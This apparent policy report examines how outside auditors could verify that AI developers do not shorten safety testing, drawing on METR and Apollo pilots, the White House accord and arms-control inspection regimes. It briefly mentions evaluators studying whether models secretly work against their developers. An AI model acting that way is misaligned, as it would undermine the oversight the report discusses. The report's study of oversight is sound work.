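METR also had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and found that they gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

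METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public wording may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A competitor would still have formed the wrong impression, and only someone with the private version could have corrected it. A developer could mislead competitors about its testing in the same way, for example by reporting that it had "completed all planned evaluations" after shortening the plan.

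### Would the same access reveal a skipped test?

Evaluators would probably notice a missing test result if they looked for one, since METR has already caught a smaller omission. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, and Anthropic was expected to revise the public version.

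The evaluator would start with the list of planned tests and look for a computer log, a set of results and a responsible person for each. If a test had no log, the evaluator could ask staff whether managers had cancelled it or a better test had replaced it. Asking should also prevent many of the false alarms that outsiders raise when they retest a model after release.

Nobody could check every test this closely, but a sample might be enough. Suppose the plan lists 40 tests, the developer skipped 4, and the evaluator checks 10 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the skipped tests is

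(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30

The evaluator therefore has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one skipped test. If the developer skipped only one test, that chance falls to 25 percent. If each check takes one person three days, the whole sample takes 30 working days, or about a fifth of the staff time that METR spent on its autumn assessment.

To deter a cut in testing, an evaluator must be likely enough to find it, and the finding must reach someone who can penalize the developer. In the earlier example, the chance of exposure had to exceed one third. If the evaluator finds the cut 70 percent of the time but redactions hide half of those findings, the chance of exposure is 35 percent, which is barely enough to deter the developer.

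A dishonest developer could also tamper with the plan. If evaluators arrive after the release, they see only the version the company kept, and managers may have deleted the cancelled tests from it. Evaluators who are present throughout can save a copy on the first day. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR wrote at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

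Embedded evaluators could also find out when employees began to use a new model, which competitors can hardly ever learn from outside.

### OpenAI's principles and its pilot

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. The principles build on safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case makes specific claims that evidence can test, and must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to examine the safety cases for training, evaluation, internal deployment and release, and to ask whether staff followed the conditions.

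This could expose a shortened test directly. If a safety case required experts to attack the model for two weeks before employees used it, an assessor would discover a test that lasted only one week. The assessor could not check a vague condition.

OpenAI also wants assessors to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how the system works inside. Developers would get time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and could request redactions.

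The pilot that followed in November was much narrower than Altman's promise of "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one assessor, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints, test records and the output of the company's monitors. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models secretly work against their developers. Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

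Transluce's task comes closest to checking how much a developer tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The reviewers may well notice if a test is missing. But they review only alignment tests, so they would have no reason to notice if OpenAI cut its biology or hacking tests.

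Apollo's agreement also allows it to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cancelled a test. Apollo would look for proof in the records and, if it found none, ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. A competitor would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but might not know what.

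The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours. It may also make staff more cautious, particularly since Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. That right at least lets readers find out which parts of the company Apollo never saw.

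### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among them.

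Under the accord, a developer should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all three and make sure someone fixes the problems they find.

None of this is a legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

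The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House published on 3 December, but they leave much unspecified.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish, and what the auditor may see |
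| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How detailed the roadmap must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the standards cover the length or range of testing |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its commitments | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

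If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor has about four working weeks before the board committee is due to meet. METR took eleven weeks to study one question. The company also has until the end of January to write its standards, so the auditor may start work before it has any standards to audit against.

The word "auditor" is equally vague. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilot as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If so, a research group that examines a single training run may count as an external auditor without looking at how the company tests its finished models.

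The main difficulty for a competitor is that the auditors' reports go to the board of the company they examined. The published commitments do not require the company to show them to a regulator, the public or the other five signatories. Google's directors could learn that Google had skipped its hacking tests without OpenAI finding out. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree to publish a short summary of each audit.

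### Levels of assurance

The companies could have borrowed a more precise scheme. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly judge only one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. Applied to a suspected cut in testing, the levels would mean roughly the following.

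| Level | What the auditors rely on | Evidence about a shortened test |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information that the company provides | The developer's own list of tests and results, plus some tests by the auditors |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, with a view of the whole organisation | Test logs, compute records, minutes of release decisions and staff interviews |
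| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Records from every team, checked against one another for gaps |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception | Records that the developer could not have forged |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice at the time and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible, and propose research and trials to make them so. METR's autumn work at Anthropic, which drew on interviews and internal data, probably came close to AAL-2, but only in assessing research speed.

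Two American companies might accept AAL-2 from each other. Forging test logs would require help from several employees, any of whom could later disclose the forgery, and the company would risk lawsuits from customers and investors. Rival governments would have far less reason to trust a developer's records and would probably want AAL-4.

An audit can also go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. For an audit of testing, the obvious assumption is that the company released the version it tested. If the company trained the model further, the audit would lapse until someone checked the new version.

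Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would presumably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. These contributors are also among the few people who have tried to audit an AI company.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

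OpenAI's principles give a developer time to fix a problem before assessors publish it, and do not involve the government. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would receive an urgent warning within 72 hours. But a skipped test is rarely an imminent risk, since nobody knows what it would have found. An evaluator who discovered a skipped test might therefore have nothing to report under the 72-hour rule, whereas an assessor following OpenAI's principles would ask whether staff had kept to the safety case.

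Neither document sets a minimum standard for the evaluators. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, objected that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. He considered it weaker in this respect than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unless auditors were licensed, they would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. A competitor relying on an audit would then also have to assess the auditor.

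The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If California's SB 53 were among them, rivals might lose some of the limited public information they now have about each other's testing. Anthropic has told lawmakers that the wording on this point was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it. Amodei's November essay includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

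### What companies do with the findings

A good audit changes little if the company can ignore it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how companies responded to outside evaluations. It draws on 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 percent, the company had published no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard that it explicitly linked to the finding.

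Companies may have fixed more problems than this suggests, because a developer that quietly repairs a flaw, or announces a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. But a competitor also sees only the public record, so for most significant findings it could not confirm that anything had changed.

Governments did little more. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings that the researchers could trace, and only one of the 40 led to binding action.

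These figures bear on how much a developer loses when an auditor exposes it. If customers and officials mostly ignore the exposure, and the loss in the earlier example falls from 300 to 120 while the gain stays at 100, the chance of exposure has to exceed 83 percent instead of one third to deter a developer from shortening its testing. More auditors would raise the chance of exposure but would not make customers or officials act on the findings.

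### Payment, access and publication

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

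METR's record since then partly rebuts the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It told the public that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold and had withheld most of the best evidence. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in both the May and November reviews, which a sceptical competitor could take as either independent confirmation or a sign of closeness. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR works by invitation and lacks the legal powers of the bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent.

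The most familiar of these problems is that an auditor who needs a client's fee has a reason to please the client. METR avoids this by taking no money from Anthropic. But donations may not cover full audits of six companies, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The accord's signatories could, for example, each pay a fixed amount into a common fund and have an independent body assign the auditors, so that no company could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

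Auditors may also hope that the company will later hire them or buy their firm. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods for its assessors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They propose standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for the friendliest auditor. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

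Standard contracts could also help with access. A company might promise the auditor access for a fixed term, such as two years, and agree that the auditor may announce any early termination. The company could still end the access early, but its competitors would know.

A rival's interests conflict most directly with the developer's over publication. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Someone still has to decide whether each redaction protects confidential information or just hides something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies publish a summary and give the full report to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full report could check the redactions. No outside authority had that responsibility when Anthropic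 refused to give the British Parliament the unredacted METR report.

Competing companies could agree to share one auditor. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its early-2026 pilot covered four companies. An auditor with the same access at each company could report, for example, that one had run 38 of its 40 planned tests and another only 25, without revealing what the tests were. Each company would need to trust the auditor not to pass its secrets to the others, so the auditor would probably need a separate team for each company.

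This arrangement would be much harder to extend to China. METR is an American nonprofit, and Chinese officials would have little reason to accept its word about an American company, whoever paid for the audit. They would want to send their own inspectors, or at least have a say in who the inspectors are.

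## Inspections under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Rival governments have inspected each other's secret sites before. In July 1988, a team of Americans moved to the Soviet town of Votkinsk to watch the gates of a missile factory, and a Soviet team began watching a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Several proposals for checking AI developers draw on these arrangements.

### Watching a factory gate

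The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years (State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987). Each side declared how many of these missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors counted them, then watched as the two sides destroyed 2,692. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could also inspect declared sites up to 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for five more. That allowed up to 185 visits in 13 years. Inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country and named the site only after landing.

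The Votkinsk factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, so satellite pictures could not show which one was leaving the plant. A permanent team of up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived next to the factory and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They could have a missile's canister opened eight times a year, and later they used an X-ray scanner as well. The Soviet Union protected its secrets by keeping the inspectors outside the gate, where they could see what left the factory but not the production line.

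Some American inspectors at Votkinsk married local staff. The Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women with language degrees to work alongside the mostly male American team, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Critics object to METR's social ties with the companies it assesses, but such ties mattered less at Votkinsk because the inspectors worked for and reported to the rival government.

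The public release of an AI model is a checkpoint similar to the gate of a missile factory. However, a developer can use a new model for months without releasing it, whereas a missile isn't used until it leaves the factory.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and gave this as a key reason for withdrawing. Russia denied the accusation. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

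### Counting warheads under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory so that American satellites could watch. The treaty relied on this notice rather than on inspectors at factory gates.

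Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and how many were on missiles at each base. Each side also marked every missile and bomber with a permanent number, called a unique identifier, and reported these numbers to the other side. It had to notify the other side when a missile moved or went into storage. An inspector who found a missile whose number had not been reported, or belonged at another base, would have had good evidence of cheating.

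New START allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that had only non-deployed ones (US State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the steps of a visit in detail. Within an hour of the inspectors naming a base, the host had to stop removing missiles from it, along with any covered object large enough to hide one. The host then declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. They could search the room for spare warheads, then seal the doors while the crew prepared the missile out of sight and put a cover over each warhead. Each inspector could then look at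 the missile for at most 15 minutes, from a spot the host chose no more than five metres away. That was long enough to count the covers but not to learn much about what was under them.

If the host said that an object on the missile was not a warhead, it could prove this with a neutron detector. The escorts first measured the background radiation, B, and then the object. The object passed if its reading was no higher than

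B + 4√B

With a background of 400 counts, the limit was 480. Random variation is about the square root of the background, or 20 counts, so a harmless object would almost never exceed the limit. The inspectors measured only objects that the host said were harmless, never a warhead. Each side could also take the other's detectors apart before they were used, to make sure they did nothing but count.

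Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year in this way. If a country had 500 deployed missiles and had overloaded just one, ten random checks would have a 2 percent chance of finding it. If it had overloaded 50, the chance of finding at least one would be 65 percent. The inspections could therefore detect large-scale cheating but not a few extra warheads. This seemed tolerable because a few would hardly change the balance between two countries with over a thousand each.

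Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and sent no more data, and the United States then withheld its own. In the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials had high confidence that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year. Without inspections and data, they could not certify that Russia had complied, though they acknowledged that having both would not have removed all the uncertainty.

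New START expired on 5 February 2026. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year without verification. After the expiry, Russia repeated that it would keep to them if the United States did (Wolf (2026), in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association (2026), in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*) and no timetable (The Korea Times (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). When asked whether he would propose inspections in all three countries, President Trump said he thought that would be fine (Kolinichenko (2026), in *Трамп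 допустил проведение инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, Китае и России*). The Federation of American Scientists considers such visits implausible in the near future and suggests that countries count each other's launchers by satellite. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether anyone inside is testing a model.

### The nuclear agency's deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors weigh and measure samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021.

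The IAEA sets "timeliness goals" for how quickly it should detect that roughly one bomb's worth of material (8 kilograms for plutonium) has gone missing. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly follow the time a country would need to turn each material into the core of a weapon.

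An inspector of AI testing could set a deadline in the same way, based on how quickly a developer profits from shortening its tests. If the gain is a month of extra sales, the developer has all of it after a month. An auditor who came every three months would arrive more than a month after the release about two-thirds of the time. For a model that could cause serious harm on its first day, even weekly audits would be too slow.

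To protect secrets, the IAEA acts as a go-between, keeping each country's detailed accounts confidential and publishing its own conclusions. A country can also refuse individual inspectors. Countries receive benefits in return for accepting inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and its chemical weapons counterpart supports peaceful chemistry, and suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications.

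For years the IAEA concentrated on what countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site where they had regularly checked declared fuel. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors already at a nuclear site see other buildings there at two hours' notice. Like Iraq, an AI developer could show auditors a perfect set of tests for one model while its staff worked with another that the auditors did not know about.

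### Managed access to chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members declare any chemical weapons they have, the plants that made them, and ordinary factories that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watches the weapons being destroyed and routinely inspects the factories.

A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. After they arrive, it has 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site and 108 hours to let them inside.

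The site may belong to a drug company or an air force with secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention therefore allows "managed access", under which the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the inspectors do not learn a commercial recipe. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of searching all of them. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

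Much of the treaty inspection process would work at an AI developer. Auditors could choose five folders of test records at random and check only whether each contained the promised number of runs. The company could hide the prompts, the model's answers and staff names.

The weakness of challenge inspections is that a country has to request one, and none had done so by 2025. A request is a public accusation that may expose an intelligence source, and it embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, but Britain did not request a challenge inspection. Annual quotas like New START's avoid this problem because inspectors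 visit whether or not they suspect a violation. Routine audits of AI developers would likewise give them no reason to take offence, and their competitors would not need to explain their suspicions.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped draft the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also made civilian medicines.

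In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments could not disprove this from a distance. They learned far more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed a Leningrad institute in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second in command, moved to the United States in 1992. That same year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the weapons programme had existed.

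Tens of thousands of people worked in the secret Soviet biological weapons program, but about 15 years passed before a senior insider came forward. If 30,000 employees each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government, there would be about a 95% chance each year that at least one would do so. But most employees knew only their own part of the work, and all of them risked prison if they talked. A country that relied on insiders to learn about a rival's AI testing might also wait through many generations of models.

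Inspections might not have uncovered the Soviet biological weapons programme quickly. American and British experts visited four of its institutes in January 1991, guided by information from the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, and their hosts still denied everything. A fermenter that grows anthrax can also grow a vaccine. Inspectors checking for shortened AI testing would face similar ambiguity, because a quiet office may mean either that managers cancelled the tests or that the tests run automatically.

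### How many releases to audit

The formula behind the earlier example of 40 planned tests applies to any random inspection. Suppose there are N items, d of them are violations, and inspectors choose n at random. The probability that they find at least one violation is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that every item they choose is clean.

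If AI developers release 20 models in a year, auditors check 5, and one developer shortened its testing of one model, then

P = 1 − C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 15/20 = 25 percent

If two of the 20 had shortened tests, the probability rises to about 45 percent:

P = 1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) = 0.447

In the opening example, a developer gained 100 from a cut and lost 300 if exposed, so the chance of exposure had to exceed one third. Five audits are therefore too few to deter a single cut, but seven would be enough, since 7/20 is 35 percent.

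A 45 percent chance of finding at least one of the two cuts is not enough to deter a developer that made both. The developer would gain 200, and if it lost 300 in total however many cuts the auditors found, its expected loss would be only 134. It would come out 66 ahead, compared with 25 for cutting once, so this penalty would encourage it to cut more. If it instead lost 300 for each shortened release the auditors discovered, seven audits would be enough to deter any number of cuts, as long as auditors always recognised a shortened test. If they recognised it only 80 percent of the time, they would need nine.

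New START inspections could rely on a much smaller sample because a country would have to put extra warheads on many missiles to gain much. An AI developer could gain a great deal by shortening the tests of one important model, so auditors would do better to check every release above some level of ability and sample the rest.

### Applying the methods to AI testing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task much as nuclear inspectors have done since Iraq. Verifiers must check both that the declared uses of large amounts of compute follow the rules and that nobody is hiding other uses. The paper suggests that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation.

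Declarations would work well for safety testing, since a developer can list its planned tests, with dates, staff and compute, before it begins. Unannounced visits may work even better, because inspectors can see the testing while it is under way. If a developer declares 20 days of expert testing but sends the experts home after ten, one visit on a random declared day has a 50 percent chance of finding them gone. Visits on two different random days have a 76 percent chance. The inspectors would need to ask for that morning's results, because managers could otherwise have staff pretend to be testing.

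Seals also have a digital equivalent. A developer could compute a fingerprint of each day's test logs and give it that evening to an outside body, which could use it to detect any later change to the logs. But like a physical seal, the fingerprint would not show whether the contents were genuine to begin with, so a developer could still invent the day's results before computing it.

The analogy to nuclear inspections is weakest once testing is over. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, and the proportions of the two in the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years. Running a safety test does not change a model's weights, so auditors who arrive afterward cannot find evidence of past testing in them and have only records and people's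 memories to rely on.

Records are also much easier to forge or delete than missiles are to hide. A chemical plant may not be able to remove every trace of nerve agent in the 108 hours before inspectors enter, but a developer could write convincing logs in that time. The rule that froze a missile base within an hour worked because guards could see a truck leave, but they would not see an employee delete a file. An AI inspection would therefore need copies or fingerprints of the records taken before the visit. Auditors could also compare the records with payrolls, invoices from outside experts and electricity use, since forging all of these consistently takes more people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would restrict the scale of AI training, which requires large numbers of chips that inspectors can count.

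Models are also harder to track than missiles because they can be copied. A missile with a unique identifier can be at only one base at a time, so a second missile with the same number reveals cheating. A developer can make any number of identical copies of a model, and can start using one on the same day that inspectors watch another being tested.

Secrets are also harder to separate from the evidence in AI testing than in weapons inspections. An inspector could count covered warheads without learning how they worked, but someone judging whether a biology test was thorough has to read the questions and answers, which may themselves be dangerous. A developer could safely share the number of test runs, but could reach that number with worthless tests.

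Testing can still be counted. Arms-control treaties also had to decide what to count, and their rules were sometimes crude. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for its bombers. Both sides accepted the rule because they could check it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how broad goals for AI could become concrete claims that another country can check. "Twenty business days between the first test and the release, on this file" is much closer to such a claim than "adequate testing".

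## A waiting period counted from a filed model fingerprint

In November 2026, several people proposed rules based on a date that someone else can check, rather than on whether a developer tested enough. Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) gives the most exact version. A developer would have to file a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before anyone in the company could use the checkpoint for anything except safety testing.

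### How Wang's scheme works

1. A legislature sets the minimum wait. Wang would start with 10 calendar days and perhaps raise the figure to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, for instance when many copies work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends the auditor the fingerprint of each one.
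3. Staff test the checkpoint until the wait ends, and may not use it for anything else.
4. The developer can then let its employees use that checkpoint for ordinary work.

Training continues during the wait because Wang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. If a developer filed a checkpoint every five days under a 14-day wait, its employees would always be working with a version between 14 and 19 days old. Wang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and researchers would keep improving their methods during the pause, so the next model would improve by more.

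The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Suppose that last model scored 100 on some index of ability, and "substantially" means five points. A developer could release a model at 103 without waiting, but would then have to wait before releasing one at 106. If the rule instead compared each model with the one just before it, the developer could keep releasing models three points apart and never wait. Weak models are exempt, and a developer that wrongly declares a family exempt faces a penalty, whose size Wang leaves open.

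In an emergency, the auditor can permit the early release of one named checkpoint, but only to deal with a specific incident. Wang gives the example of a developer that needs its newly repaired model at once to stop the harm another AI is doing. The body that sets the standards then confirms or revokes the permission. Competitors would probably want to know how often this happened, and the auditor could publish the number without revealing anything confidential.

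A fixed wait also makes it less profitable to cut tests. In the opening example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, the chance of exposure had to exceed one third to deter the developer. If the model has to wait anyway, skipping the tests gains no time and saves only the cost of the testers and their computers. If that saving is worth 10, a 4 percent chance of exposure is enough. The developer would still gain a great deal by releasing before the wait ends, so that becomes the main thing to check.

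The waiting period works only if it lasts about as long as proper testing. Ten calendar days include six to eight business days, far fewer than the 20 that the EU Code of Practice gives as an example. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* finds that METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active testing. A developer that needed four weeks of testing but had to wait only ten days could still release 18 days sooner by cutting its testing short.

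### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's commitment

On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and announced that Anthropic would adopt a 14-day version immediately. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Both versions cover less internal use than Wang's.

| | Wang's scheme | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's commitment |
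|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen | 14 days, which Anthropic may lengthen |
| Start | When the developer files the fingerprint | After training | After training |
| Models | Families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier |
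| What the developer may not do | Use the model internally, except for safety testing | Use it to make future frontier models more capable | Use it for research aimed at making future models more capable |

Anthropic's employees could therefore use a new model on its first day to write billing software or to study AI safety. An outsider would have to judge the purpose of each use, which is much harder than checking a date. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's observation that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and other mundane jobs. Some of that code helps train the next model. The commitment also doesn't specify how long Anthropic must test a model before selling it.

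The end of training is also open to interpretation. Suppose a developer finishes the long first stage of training on 1 March and fine-tunes the model until 20 March. If it counts 14 days from 1 March, the wait ends before the model is finished. A filed fingerprint would avoid this ambiguity because it identifies one particular file.

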